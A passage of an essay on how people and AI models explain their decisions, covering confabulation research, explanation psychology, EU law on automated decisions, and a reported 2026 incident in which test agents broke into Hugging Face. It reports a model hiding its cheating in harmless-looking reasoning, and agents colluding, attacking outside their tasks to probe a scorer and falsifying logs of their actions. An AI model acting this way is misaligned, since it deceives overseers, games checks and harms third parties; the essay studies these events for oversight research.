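The most consistent similarity is that the shoppers and the models both left the influence out of their explanations, even though the shoppers could see where the stockings lay and the hint was in the models' input. In both cases the influence was a bad reason for the decision, and the explanation gave a better one. A person trying to justify the choice would have done the same, so these errors are hard to detect from the explanation alone.

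Both people and models also use common knowledge to fill gaps in what they know about their own decisions. Students who hadn't read the passage about the crib predicted the same effect that the others wrongly reported, and Claude described the textbook method of addition. But people's common knowledge is at least about people, whereas models learned theirs mainly from human writing. A model may therefore describe how a human would have decided, a mistake with no real counterpart in people.

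People and models also differ greatly in how training affects their explanations. Teaching people to report their own motives better is slow, and Morris and colleagues found no trait that predicted who was good at it. Plunkett and colleagues substantially raised the accuracy of their models' reports with 50 examples. Training can also make a model's explanations less accurate. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat on its tasks. When the researchers penalised it for chains of thought that revealed the cheating, it kept cheating but wrote chains that looked harmless. People hide their motives too, but no one can directly adjust a person's brain to stop them from revealing those motives.

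Barez and colleagues give this as one reason to hold models to a higher standard of faithfulness than people. Another is that we can check a human expert's account against documents and other evidence, while readers often accept a chain of thought without checking it against anything else. A third is that it is generally acceptable to examine a model's internals, but not to examine someone's brain to check their honesty. The first and third reasons concern what outsiders can do, so they would apply even if models and people explained themselves equally well.

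### Explanation by cross-examination

Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, a professor of mathematical genomics, suggest in an article for Warwick Business School that if nobody's explanations are reliable on their own, the answer may be to question them. They start from the same comparison as Altman, and add that people get along by challenging one another's reasons and checking whether those reasons stay consistent. They see explanation as something two sides reach through conversation, and they think people could do the same with AI.

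Chater and Myers want users to ask a system for justifications, ask what it would say if an assumption changed, and confront it with contradictions. They want this questioning to continue for as long as the system is in use, including after a company has finished its safety tests.

They concede that people can assume other people's minds are roughly like their own, but can't assume this of a language model. They also concede that a model's justification may have no reliable connection with the calculation behind its answer, and that a system could pass every test in conversation and still be unreliable or be trying to deceive its questioner. They accept that research on internal mechanisms matters for safety, and limit their claim to everyday trust.

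Morris and colleagues found that people know quite a lot about how they weigh the attributes of a home, and more than an observer could work out. The claim that people confabulate because they have no conscious access to the processes that drive their behaviour is therefore overstated. Human explanations may succeed partly because they are often right, and not only because other people test them.

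Questioning can also fail when people are badly wrong about themselves. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley found in the 1960s that people are less likely to help someone in trouble when other witnesses are present. According to Nisbett and Wilson, Latané and Darley asked participants about this "subtly, directly, tactfully, bluntly", and the participants kept denying that the others had influenced them. Outsiders who heard a description of the experiments also expected the other witnesses to make no difference, so an ordinary questioner would have believed the denials, which contained no contradictions for cross-examination to expose.

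Changing the facts of a case tests an explanation better than only asking about them. If a bank asks its language model whether halving an applicant's debt would have changed its recommendation, the answer is another self-report, but the bank can check it by rerunning the application with the debt halved. To test a loan officer, the bank could slip an altered copy of the file into her work a few months later, but she might recognise it or have changed her standards by then.

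Consistency also means something different for a model. A person who repeats a reason may be keeping to it, as Peters would expect, but a model may repeat one only because its earlier answer is still in the conversation. The bank could avoid this by asking the model in a hundred new conversations. But if Claude 3.5 Haiku said in a hundred conversations that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, its answers would be consistent and still wrong.

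## What people accept as an explanation

Chater and Myers want ordinary users to question AI systems and judge the answers. This works only if the explanations that satisfy people also help them understand the system. The philosopher Petri Ylikoski argues in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) that people's sense of understanding often doesn't match their actual understanding. The sense of understanding is a feeling, whereas understanding is an ability that lets people predict what a system will do or notice when it has made a mistake.

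Suppose the bank tells C that it refused the loan because of C's £30,000 debt, and C finds this clear and sensible. The bank then asks C to guess what happened to D, who had the same debt but an income of £70,000. C guesses that D was refused too, but the bank approved D because its rule weighs debt against income. The explanation was true and satisfied C, but it didn't help C predict D's result. Psychologists can use a rating scale to measure satisfaction and a test like this one to measure the ability to predict. Many of the best-known experiments on explanation use only the rating scale.

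### The illusion of explanatory depth

In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how well people judge their own understanding of everyday things. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step accounts of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, they gave lower ratings.

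Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People were less overconfident about their knowledge of capital cities, film plots and recipes, so general overconfidence can't fully explain the illusion. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, reported the same illusion in children.

When people give the first rating, they may partly be answering a different question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" while connecting a phone to a speaker wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. Similarly, people who rate their understanding of a zip highly may be thinking of how to use one. They do know how to use it, so they can predict what it will do when they pull it, but they wrongly assume that they also know how its parts produce that result.

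In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with changes that make the drop in ratings harder to interpret. In the first of their three studies, 240 people rated how well they understood six devices, including a zip and a helicopter, then explained one and rated all six again. The average rating fell from 3.99 to 3.60 for the device they had explained and from 3.99 to 3.45 for the others, so trying to explain one device apparently made people doubt their understanding of the rest as well.

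The second study added a group who copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. Their ratings also fell, from 3.56 to 3.37, about half as much as the ratings of people who had explained something. Part of the explainers' drop therefore comes from giving a second rating. Explaining does lower people's confidence, but the effect is small and may not come from discovering a particular gap in their knowledge.

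### Brain detail that explains nothing

If people can't easily tell how deeply they understand something, they may also mistake technical detail for depth. *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008) tested this with descriptions of psychological findings. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view. A bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only repeats the finding.

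Some participants read these explanations with an added statement that brain scans linked the effect to frontal lobe circuits known to be involved in self-knowledge. The statement adds nothing, because nobody doubted that the brain was involved, and it doesn't explain how those circuits would produce the error. The participants were 81 people without special training, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations to the bad, but the irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to the untrained people and the students. It didn't make bad explanations more satisfying to the experts, and it made good ones less satisfying to them.

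The added sentence also made the explanations longer, and people may have been responding to the length instead. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) separated the effects of length and neuroscience in a study of 322 people and found that each increased satisfaction. In a second study, 255 people compared good and bad explanations side by side. They usually chose the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience.

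Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor suggest in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect* that neuroscience may not be special in this respect. They later found a similar preference in several sciences for explanations that mention smaller parts or more basic processes, even when these are irrelevant. People seem to expect a lower-level description to be a better explanation, the assumption Putnam attacked with his peg-and-board example.

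Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild but reliable effect among laypeople. Their own results were less uniform. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen each rated one explanation of the finding about shared knowledge, on a scale from −2 to 2:

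| Explanation | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Bad | −0.04 | 0.07 |

Here the neuroscience made the good explanation less appealing and the bad one barely more appealing. Results varied widely from class to class, and the pattern became stable only after about 400 students.

Väth and colleagues then ran an online study of all 18 findings with 430 people, less than half the number they had planned. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise, as in 2008, but they found no sign that it helped bad explanations more than good ones. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, a small gap given that the bad ones explained nothing. Some experts rated bad explanations 2 or 3.

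The 2008 experiment didn't use any pictures of brains, as Martha Farah and Cayce Hook point out in *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”* (2013), but popular accounts often extend its result to brain images. In a separate 2008 study, McCabe and Castel reported that brain images make scientific claims more convincing, but later studies failed to reproduce this, according to *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction*.

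Nobody in these studies read about artificial neurons, so applying the results to AI is an inference. The inference is fairly natural, since "the bank refused C because both hidden units were at zero" has the same form as the sentence about the frontal lobe. It names parts and gives their state but leaves out what would have changed the decision. A simple test is to delete the sentence about the units and see whether readers get worse at predicting the network's outputs. Here they would not, but they would if the deleted sentence said that an extra unit makes the bank refuse very rich applicants.

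### Judges, recruiters and radiologists

In his comparison, Altman assumes that people understand human decisions no better than a network's. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, agree that both are black boxes but propose that people don't see them that way. In three experiments, about 1,200 people recruited online considered how either a person or an algorithm does a job. The person was a judge assessing the risk that a defendant will reoffend, a recruiter evaluating video interviews, or a radiologist reading a scan. Half rated their understanding of the process from 1 to 7 straight away, and the other half first had to explain it in detail.

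| Decision-maker | Average rating given straight away | Average rating given after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm assessing defendants | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm assessing applicants | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

People who didn't have to explain first thought they understood the humans much better. The gaps were 0.9 to 1 standard deviation (a measure of how much individual ratings vary), which is large for an experiment of this kind. Among people who had to explain first, the gaps were only 0.1 to 0.4. The drop that Meyers and colleagues found after any second rating can't explain this difference, because each participant here gave only one rating.

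Bonezzi and colleagues think people imagine how they would make the decision themselves, and assume that another person does it much the same way. To test this, they told some of 400 new participants that ordinary people are good at judging whether a defendant will reoffend, and others that they are bad at it. The first group rated their understanding of the judge's decision-making at 4.64 on average, compared with 3.76 in the second. The message made almost no difference to ratings of the algorithm (3.96 and 3.99).

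In another experiment with 400 people, some first wrote about how they differed from the radiologist or the algorithm. This lowered their sense of understanding the radiologist from 4.17 to 3.25 and removed the radiologist's advantage over the algorithm. The result may matter for language models, which write like people and can give reasons for their answers. If feeling similar to a decision-maker creates a sense of understanding, a language model could create it without working like a person. Bonezzi and colleagues did not test this, because their algorithms only scored defendants, applicants and scans.

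Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (2021), found the same illusion about doctors in five preregistered experiments with 2,699 people. Participants believed they understood a human's medical decisions better than an algorithm's, which made them more reluctant to use the algorithm. Brief explanations of how the algorithm reached its decisions made people feel they understood it better and made them more willing to use it. But their greater willingness doesn't show that they could tell a correct diagnosis from a wrong one.

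The word "illusion" is stronger than either group's measurements support. The ratings show that people lose confidence when they must set out a judge's reasoning step by step, but neither group asked them to predict a judge's decisions. Someone who can't list the steps may still correctly predict that a judge will regard a violent record as worse than a parking offence. Imagining oneself in another person's place can work well when the two are alike, but it fails when they share a mistaken theory, as did the students who guessed wrongly about the effect of the messy crib.

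People's demands for explanation differ less between humans and algorithms than their sense of understanding does. *Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box* reports three more experiments, in which about 600 people rated how far a human or an algorithm should have to explain its decision. They demanded more of algorithms, by 0.59 standard deviations for decisions about defendants, 0.73 for job applicants and 0.36 for scans. But they also wanted explanations from judges, recruiters and radiologists, with average ratings between 4.73 and 5.43 out of 7, well above the middle of the scale. Whether people should ask more of algorithms is a separate, ethical question.

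### What kind of explanation people want

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He complained that most researchers who built explanation tools relied on their own intuition about what makes an explanation good. According to the literature he reviewed, people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. They expect one or two causes out of many, and they find causes more helpful than statements of probability. They also treat explaining as part of a conversation, in which the speaker leaves out what the listener already knows.

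A bank that followed this advice would give C one sentence. C knows the size of the debt but may not know that the bank counts it twice against income, so the most useful sentence might be "with your income, we could have lent to you if you owed £22,500". This sentence would also have helped C predict D's result better than "your debt was too large" did.

Selection also lets the explainer mislead. A bank can mention the debts, leave out the postcode, and still give C the short, relevant answer that people like. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists other preferences that have little to do with truth. People are drawn to longer explanations, to those that cite a purpose even where there is none, and to those that attach an empty label to the thing being explained. Miller's findings describe what people look for in explanations, so a designer can use them to present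 a true account well or to make a false one more convincing.

People don't always put explanation first when it means giving up accuracy. Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues ran seven studies with 2,475 people for *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Participants wanted AI systems to be interpretable, especially when the stakes were high or the system was distributing something scarce. But when they had to trade interpretability against accuracy, they prioritized accuracy under those same conditions.

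This seems to support Hinton's view that regulators should judge systems by their performance, but the choice makes sense only if someone has properly measured the accuracy in the conditions where the system will be used. A patient rarely knows whether anyone has done this for the system reading her scan, and she may want an explanation partly to find out whether it is wrong in her case.

### Whether explanations help people spot errors

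Researchers who study explanations of AI outputs have long known that they need to measure more than satisfaction. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 user studies, describes an earlier scheme with four kinds of measure: how good the explanation is, how satisfied users are with it, users' mental model of the system, and how well user and system perform together. An explanation can score highly on satisfaction without changing users' mental model or their performance with the system.

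In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Language models have since made explanations more fluent, and the problem remains. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues reported a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. People relied more on the model's answers when they came with explanations, whether the answers were right or wrong.

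People relied less on wrong answers when the response gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. This partly supports Chater and Myers, since people do notice contradictions and become more careful. Noticing contradictions doesn't help when the explanation of a wrong answer is consistent.

In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read a model's standard explanations overestimated how often its answers were correct. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's own uncertainty, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They improved because the wording indicated how reliable an answer was, and they didn't need to know how the model had reached it.

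An explanation may make people feel they understand something even if they never read it. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* that people felt they understood an algorithm better if they merely believed they could look up an explanation, and that this could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that easy access to answers from search engines and AI will make illusions of understanding more common.

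Explanations can reduce misplaced trust when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. People relied less on its wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze alone. A route drawn through a maze is unusually easy to check, because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. A loan applicant who is told "your debts were too large" can't check that explanation in the same way.

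None of these studies can show that a satisfying explanation is true. They compare people's ratings or decisions with one another or with the right answers, not with what happened inside the system. Even an explanation that helps people catch errors may be unfaithful. Suppose the bank's language model again gives an applicant's debts as the reason for refusing her, when her postcode decided the case. A clerk sees that she owes only £500 and overturns the refusal. The explanation would count as a success in a user study because it helped him correct the decision, but it helped only because it was obviously wrong. He still wouldn't know about the postcode, and he would accept the refusal of her neighbour, who owes £40,000 and earns enough to qualify.

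## When a decision must be accounted for

An explanation that sounds satisfying may not be enough if C wants to contest the bank's refusal or a regulator asks the bank to justify it. If a loan officer had refused C, the bank would normally explain the refusal in a sentence or two about C's finances. Philosophers disagree about whether the bank owes C more than that when a network made the decision.

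### The charge of a double standard

John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics of opaque AI expect too much of it because they overestimate how transparent people are. Their argument has two premises, in the version that Hill gives in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
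2. If they are, it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.

Zerilli and colleagues support the first premise with evidence that people confabulate about their motives. A loan officer may form an impression within seconds and favour a well-dressed applicant. A judge may decide what would be fair and then search for a precedent to support it. Higher courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was honest. Even when a judge states how much weight each factor had in sentencing, nobody can inspect the process that set the weights.

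The second premise relies on people finding brief reasons good enough for most purposes. Zerilli and colleagues think longer and more technical explanations would often be less useful. They object to a 2018 recommendation by a House of Lords committee that nobody should use an AI system with a substantial effect on people's lives unless it can give "a full and satisfactory explanation". The committee accepted that this might delay the use of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues reply that human decision-makers in the same fields can't meet this standard either, and that the standard could keep out the tools that would improve those fields most.

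They still want people to have a legal right to an explanation. C should get from the network roughly the explanation a good loan officer would give, such as a list of the factors that counted most or the change that would have led to approval. They think scrutiny should depend on what is at stake, whether a person or a machine decides. As a likely exception, they accept that regulators could reasonably hold AI to a stricter standard if it became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

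The bank can rerun C's application, so the first premise looks stronger if it covers what outsiders can find out as well as what a decider can report. But this broader version makes the second premise harder to defend, because people usually expect more of those who are more capable.

### Replies to the argument

In a 2022 reply, the philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued that two kinds of situation call for a higher standard. One is when a system's design is at fault. In 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 Max crashed, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor caused an automatic system to push the nose down. To prevent another crash, engineers need to know that the design relied on a single sensor. They would not learn this from an explanation that the system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it.

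The bank would face the same problem if its network had the extra unit that refuses very rich applicants, because the explanation "We doubted that you could repay" would hide the fault. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that people sometimes need this kind of explanation for human behaviour too. If a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily, the disorder explains the swearing better than any intention does. But neuroscientists can seldom explain a person's decisions this way, whereas engineers can often explain a machine's. Engineers also choose the machine's design, so they are more responsible for it than anyone is for another person's brain.

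This reply attacks the second premise. It is most convincing when something has gone wrong. In his later paper, Zerilli also discussed when an explanation has to go deeper than reasons. But the bank followed its rule exactly when it refused C. The bank owes its engineers and regulators an account of the design, but C could contest the decision without one.

Günther and Kasirzadeh's other situation challenges the first premise. They imagine an image classifier that detects dogs partly from an odd arithmetical combination of pixel values that people have no word for. Nobody can say what the network "believes" about the picture in a way that helps predict its next answer. By Dennett's standard, then, its answer can't be explained by reasons, whereas a human decider can at least offer such an explanation.

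A bank that assessed C from thousands of raw payment records might be in this position. It wouldn't be if it used only income and debt, because C understands both and can see what a change in either would do. Researchers might later work out what an obscure combination of payment records stands for, so a network that is unexplainable in this sense may not stay that way.

Hill accepts the first premise but rejects the second, because he thinks the hidden processes in people and AI systems are different. Those behind human decisions evolved slowly, in similar surroundings, and are much the same in everyone. AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data with very different goals. Hill takes his most extreme example from Nick Bostrom, who warned that an AI with a badly chosen goal might turn the universe into paper clips. Hill says no human decision-maker would choose that, however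 obscure human thinking may be.

Hill's more ordinary worry, which applies to C, is that a network may put people at a disadvantage in ways nobody has thought to check, and then give reasons that sound normal. A loan officer's prejudice will probably be of a familiar kind, such as a dislike of C's street, and regulators know to look for it. Hill denies that distrusting the network more is a double standard, because he would also distrust a new kind of human whose hidden processes were as varied and unpredictable.

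Hill compares AI systems in general with humans in general. Within one bank, the humans may differ more, because a single network with fixed weights applies the same rule to every applicant, while 50 loan officers may have 50 sets of prejudices. Whether C should worry depends on how thoroughly the bank has tested this particular network. Hill's argument therefore supports testing systems and studying their internals more than it supports giving applicants longer explanations, especially since he fears explanations that merely sound right.

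The second premise also assumes that the explanations people get from human deciders are good enough. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) accepts that nobody expects a hiring committee to describe its members' neurons, and that "lacks the relevant work experience" is the usual level of detail. But it argues that opaque decisions threaten people's control over their own lives whether a person or a machine makes them. If C doesn't know what would change the bank's mind, C can't sensibly choose between paying off debt and looking for a better-paid job. A vague loan officer would owe C a better explanation for the same reason, so the argument supports more transparency from both people and machines.

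Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, also values explanations partly because they help people plan, but she points out that other purposes require different information. To plan, C needs to know which factors made a difference. To judge whether the refusal was fair, C also needs to know how the bank treated other applicants, for instance whether it required a higher salary from some than from others. A regulator worried about harm to society as a whole would need still more information.

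Taylor doubts that opaque systems can supply all this. She adds that a good reason for wanting explanations isn't enough to establish a right to them, because the burden a right puts on others must also be justified. She recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes, which is close to Hinton's view. An audit of outcomes could show that the bank refuses too many people from one district, but C couldn't learn from it which debt to pay off.

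In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* (2023), David Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl start from how the bank should treat C, rather than what it should tell C. They argue that people who make important decisions about others owe them due consideration, which includes taking the relevant facts into account and responding properly to those facts. A bank that relies on a system it doesn't understand may be unable to tell whether it has given C due consideration. It could then have wronged C even if the refusal was correct and C never asked for a reason.

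This too is an objection to the second premise. An officer can weigh C's circumstances carefully without being able to describe how she did it, so two equally opaque deciders may not give C equal consideration. She would fail the same duty if she decided based on C's clothes. The bank could meet the duty without tracing every unit if it knew the margin rule, had checked it against unusual applicants and had good reason to use it. Peters's argument that people tend to live by the reasons they give is another reason to think that equal opacity doesn't settle the matter.

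### Asking why a decision is correct

Anantharaman Muralidharan and Julian Savulescu (2026) think both sides are comparing the wrong thing. They want AI systems to help people understand why a decision is correct, which they call justifiability, and they argue that people then don't need to know how the system reached the decision. They describe a system in which one model makes a recommendation and a second writes an argument for it. The argument need not match the first model's processing. A human then decides whether to accept the recommendation.

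One of their examples is a man with advanced cancer who comes from a culture in which shared meals matter a great deal. Chemotherapy might give him more years but would probably spoil his enjoyment of food. An algorithm recommends palliative care, partly because of his ethnicity. Learning that his ethnicity was a factor wouldn't help him or his doctor judge whether the advice is right. An argument that connects the side effects with what he values would help, and his doctor had overlooked that connection.

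Muralidharan and Savulescu also discuss a bank that refuses a loan to a black applicant with a credit score of 680, saying he needed 720. The bank usually refuses white applicants in similar circumstances only if their scores are below 660. Either threshold might be reasonable, so the unfairness shows only when someone compares cases. They recommend regular audits to check that the stated justifications are consistent. They don't think examining the network would replace these audits, because even a fair network might use race, or something that correlates with it, to predict repayment.

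Their position supports Zerilli and colleagues' conclusion that demands for transparent AI are mistaken, but without relying on the claim that human decisions are opaque. For C, it would mean an argument, based on loan records, that someone with C's income and debts is unlikely to repay.

The proposal works poorly for the applicant who was refused because of her postcode while the model cited her debts. If her debts are heavy, the justification may be sound, and the person checking it will agree. An audit would catch the problem only if it happened to compare her with people who had similar debts but lived elsewhere. Rerunning her application with another postcode would expose it immediately. Muralidharan and Savulescu could reply that a correct refusal is still correct even if the network reached it badly. But if the bank lends to people with the same debts in other postcodes, it has still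 treated her worse than them, and the justification gives her no way to find out.

### What European law requires

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018. It gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer makes a decision about them without human involvement and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. A non-binding introductory passage, which guides interpretation of the law, mentions a right to "obtain an explanation of the decision reached" and to challenge it, as Walmsley notes in *AI and the Value of Transparency*.

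Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The phrase "meaningful information" is also too vague to settle what an explanation must contain. Taylor observes that being told an opaque algorithm made the decision is meaningful information of a kind, but would be useless to most people who ask.

The Court of Justice of the European Union answered much of this on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating business, found the customer not creditworthy enough. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed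 description of every step is enough.

The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

If C's bank were in the EU and its network decided alone, the judgment would probably apply to some possible answers as follows:

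| What the bank tells C | Is it enough? |
|---|---|
| The trace: 5, 3, 0, 0, 0 | No. It lists the steps without making them intelligible. |
| The equations for h₁, h₂ and the output | No. It is only a formula. |
| "We count debt twice against income. With your income, we would have approved a debt of £22,500." | Probably. |
| "Your debts were too large", when the postcode decided the case | No. The bank didn't apply that principle. |

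The Court therefore requires an explanation at a level close to the margin rule, above the units, that includes the kind of what-if information Woodward expects. The words "actually applied" also require the explanation to be faithful, so a sound argument for the refusal, of the sort Muralidharan and Savulescu recommend, wouldn't satisfy the Court if the network had reached its decision differently. If debt and postcode both counted, a true what-if statement about debt alone would still omit one of the principles that the bank had applied.

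Article 86 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers decisions that a person or organisation makes based on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's credit. It therefore applies to many cases where a loan officer makes the final decision. The GDPR also covers some of these cases, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

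Under Article 86, the bank must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. C might learn that the system rated the application as high risk, that the officer followed the rating, and that debt relative to income was the main factor. This is an explanation by reasons that also identifies who or what contributed them. The article doesn't mention the system's logic, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

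Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that came into force on 27 July postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is in a separate chapter from those duties, so its starting date is debatable. But it covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, so C probably couldn't rely on it before 2 December 2027.

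Human officials have a similar duty. The Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the EU's administration to give reasons for its decisions. The EU courts expect a statement clear enough for the person affected to understand and challenge the decision, and for a court to review it. The statement needn't cover every relevant fact or point of law, or describe what went on in an official's mind. If someone claims that officials acted for a hidden purpose, the courts look for objective and consistent evidence that this was their main aim.

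European law thus requires much the same level of explanation from officials and machines. Zerilli and colleagues worried that regulation would require disclosure of a network's inner workings, but the Court has ruled that merely describing those workings is not an adequate answer to the person affected. The law is still stricter about machines, because neither the GDPR rule nor Article 86 obliges a private loan officer who refuses C without using any automated system to explain why.

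### What motivated the agents that attacked Hugging Face

Investigators sometimes have to explain why a system did something nobody intended. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks by running commands on a computer. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then allowed three outside researchers to spend six days at its offices studying what the agents had done and why. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

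Their findings appeared on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 communicated with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marked the agents' work, rather than by stealing answers.

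The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. These showed that many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to pass anyway. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the expected answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers and would fail any agent that had cheated.

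This sequence supports METR's conclusion. Agents that could already produce the answers had little reason to steal them, but a strong reason to find out how the scorer worked. The explanation has the form Davidson described, a want and a belief that together make sense of an act. As far as METR could tell, the belief was false, because OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. The agents' mistaken belief can therefore explain why they wanted to get around the check, but facts about the real scorer can't. Agents also recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, so ignorance of the limits doesn't explain why they joined.

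METR qualified its conclusion about motive with the word "seemed" but gave no probability. It described its answers to the questions it had agreed to investigate as preliminary. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable". Their data was also missing a small part of the relevant activity. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under investigation had successfully falsified parts of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale.

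The investigators also depended on the company whose systems they were studying. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, so METR had to paraphrase others. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report noted it. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the version posted on the forum LessWrong, objected to these terms and wanted outsiders to have the same kind of access and editorial independence as American transport accident investigators.

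Even complete records would leave some questions about motive unanswered. Written reasoning can omit what influenced a model. In this case the model's messages and actions agree with its written reasoning, which supports it, but a trained habit of trying anything that might earn a passing score could leave a very similar record. Smith and colleagues had the same difficulty telling a deceptive plan from a reflex.

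It is also unclear how well one motive explains the behavior of 700 agents. A single agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the message board during its active periods. In the investigators' random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work traceable to it. Some agents risked their own results by running experiments to get information for the group. An agent may therefore have joined because another agent asked it to, while the project as a whole aimed at the scorer. At least one agent refused to take part, writing that what was happening was malicious. The motive that METR identified doesn't explain why that agent refused while others joined.

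METR's investigation did not cover the earlier incidents during training, so it couldn't establish where the agents' willingness to attack came from. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full inquiry should examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR expects such an inquiry to take weeks or months.

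Detectives and courts establish a person's motive from much the same evidence. They read a suspect's messages and notes, reconstruct what he did, and ask what he stood to gain. If a burglar broke into a safe but already had copies of the documents inside, he was probably after something else. Detectives and courts don't need to know which of his nerve cells fired, and METR likewise reached its conclusion without reporting on individual units.

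Investigators have some advantages when the suspect is human. They want many of the same things as the suspect, such as money and safety, so they can usually tell a likely motive from a strange one. They had no such experience with agents that cared about a scorer. Police can also search premises without the owner's invitation and question a suspect who remembers what he did. OpenAI could continue a saved transcript and ask the agent why it joined, but the answer would be another self-report.

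On the other hand, few burglars write down their reasoning at every step, and no court can repeat a burglary to see whether the burglar would still break in if he knew the safe was empty. OpenAI could repeat its test in a securely isolated copy of the original setting and truthfully tell the agents that the scorer would not check how they got their answers. If METR is right about the agents' motive, far fewer of them should attack.
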